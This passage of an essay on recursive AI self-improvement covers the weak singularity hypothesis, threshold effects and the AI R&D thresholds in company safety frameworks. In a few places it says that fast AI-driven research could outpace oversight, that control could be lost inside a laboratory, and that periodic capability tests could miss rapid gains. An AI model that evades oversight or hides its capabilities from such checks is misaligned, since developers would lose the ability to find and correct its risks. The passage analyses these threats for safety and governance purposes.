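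The paper also suggests that the spread of AI technology could preserve checks on power. It cites an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are four months behind the best private ones. But if this gap stayed at four months while progress ran ten times as fast, the best private models would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### The weak singularity hypothesis

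Philosophers have mostly argued about a stronger claim than any of these risks requires. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* criticises the idea that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer such criticism in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version. They also think the arguments for the weak version are considerably more convincing and the objections much less so. The other half of their paper defends the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position on the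 weak version. It rates the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon change AI abilities in ways that matter for safety.

A limited jump in ability can be nearly as bad as an unlimited one, because many dangers depend on passing a threshold. If a hospital's defences stop every attacker below a certain skill level, an AI that rises just above that level can do most of the damage that a far more skilled one could.

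The weak version also relies on a weaker form of Chalmers's correlation premise. Hacking would have to keep improving along with AI research only over a moderate range, where there is already some evidence that it does, and the link could break at extreme levels without affecting the argument. But a smaller jump in AI research ability would also bring smaller gains in other abilities, especially those such as strategy that may improve only slowly with it. The weak version is therefore nearly as worrying as the strong one for hacking and the loss of oversight, but much less worrying for outcomes that depend on strategy.

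### AI R&D as a threshold of its own

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities would require stronger precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement reaches the highest level when AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework also has separate levels for machine learning research, and Anthropic's has the threshold of doubled progress that the company told investors it might soon meet.

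Unlike the other thresholds, the AI R&D threshold harms nobody directly when a model crosses it. A model that passes a biological threshold might help someone make a weapon, while a model that passes this one speeds up the arrival of other models. OpenAI tracks it because a large acceleration could make new abilities and risks appear faster than the company's oversight could find and deal with them. Toner and colleagues give the same reason, and add that people would understand less of the research. The GovAI paper proposes that governments use a similar test, with stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI R&D or exceed some threshold. It says current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report.

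Reed thinks this attention to AI R&D may be misplaced. If he is right that systems will gain most abilities by working in the economy, a highly automated AI laboratory would be a poor warning sign of danger in fields such as drug development or military strategy. Widespread deployment, and contracts that give AI companies access to other firms' records, would be better warning signs.

His objection is persuasive for those fields but weak for hacking, or for a loss of control inside a laboratory, which can happen before anyone deploys the system. A company's cyber threshold may already cover hacking, but the company applies it by testing models only from time to time. Tests every three months would miss at most three months of progress today, but if progress were ten times as fast, they could miss what would now take two and a half years.
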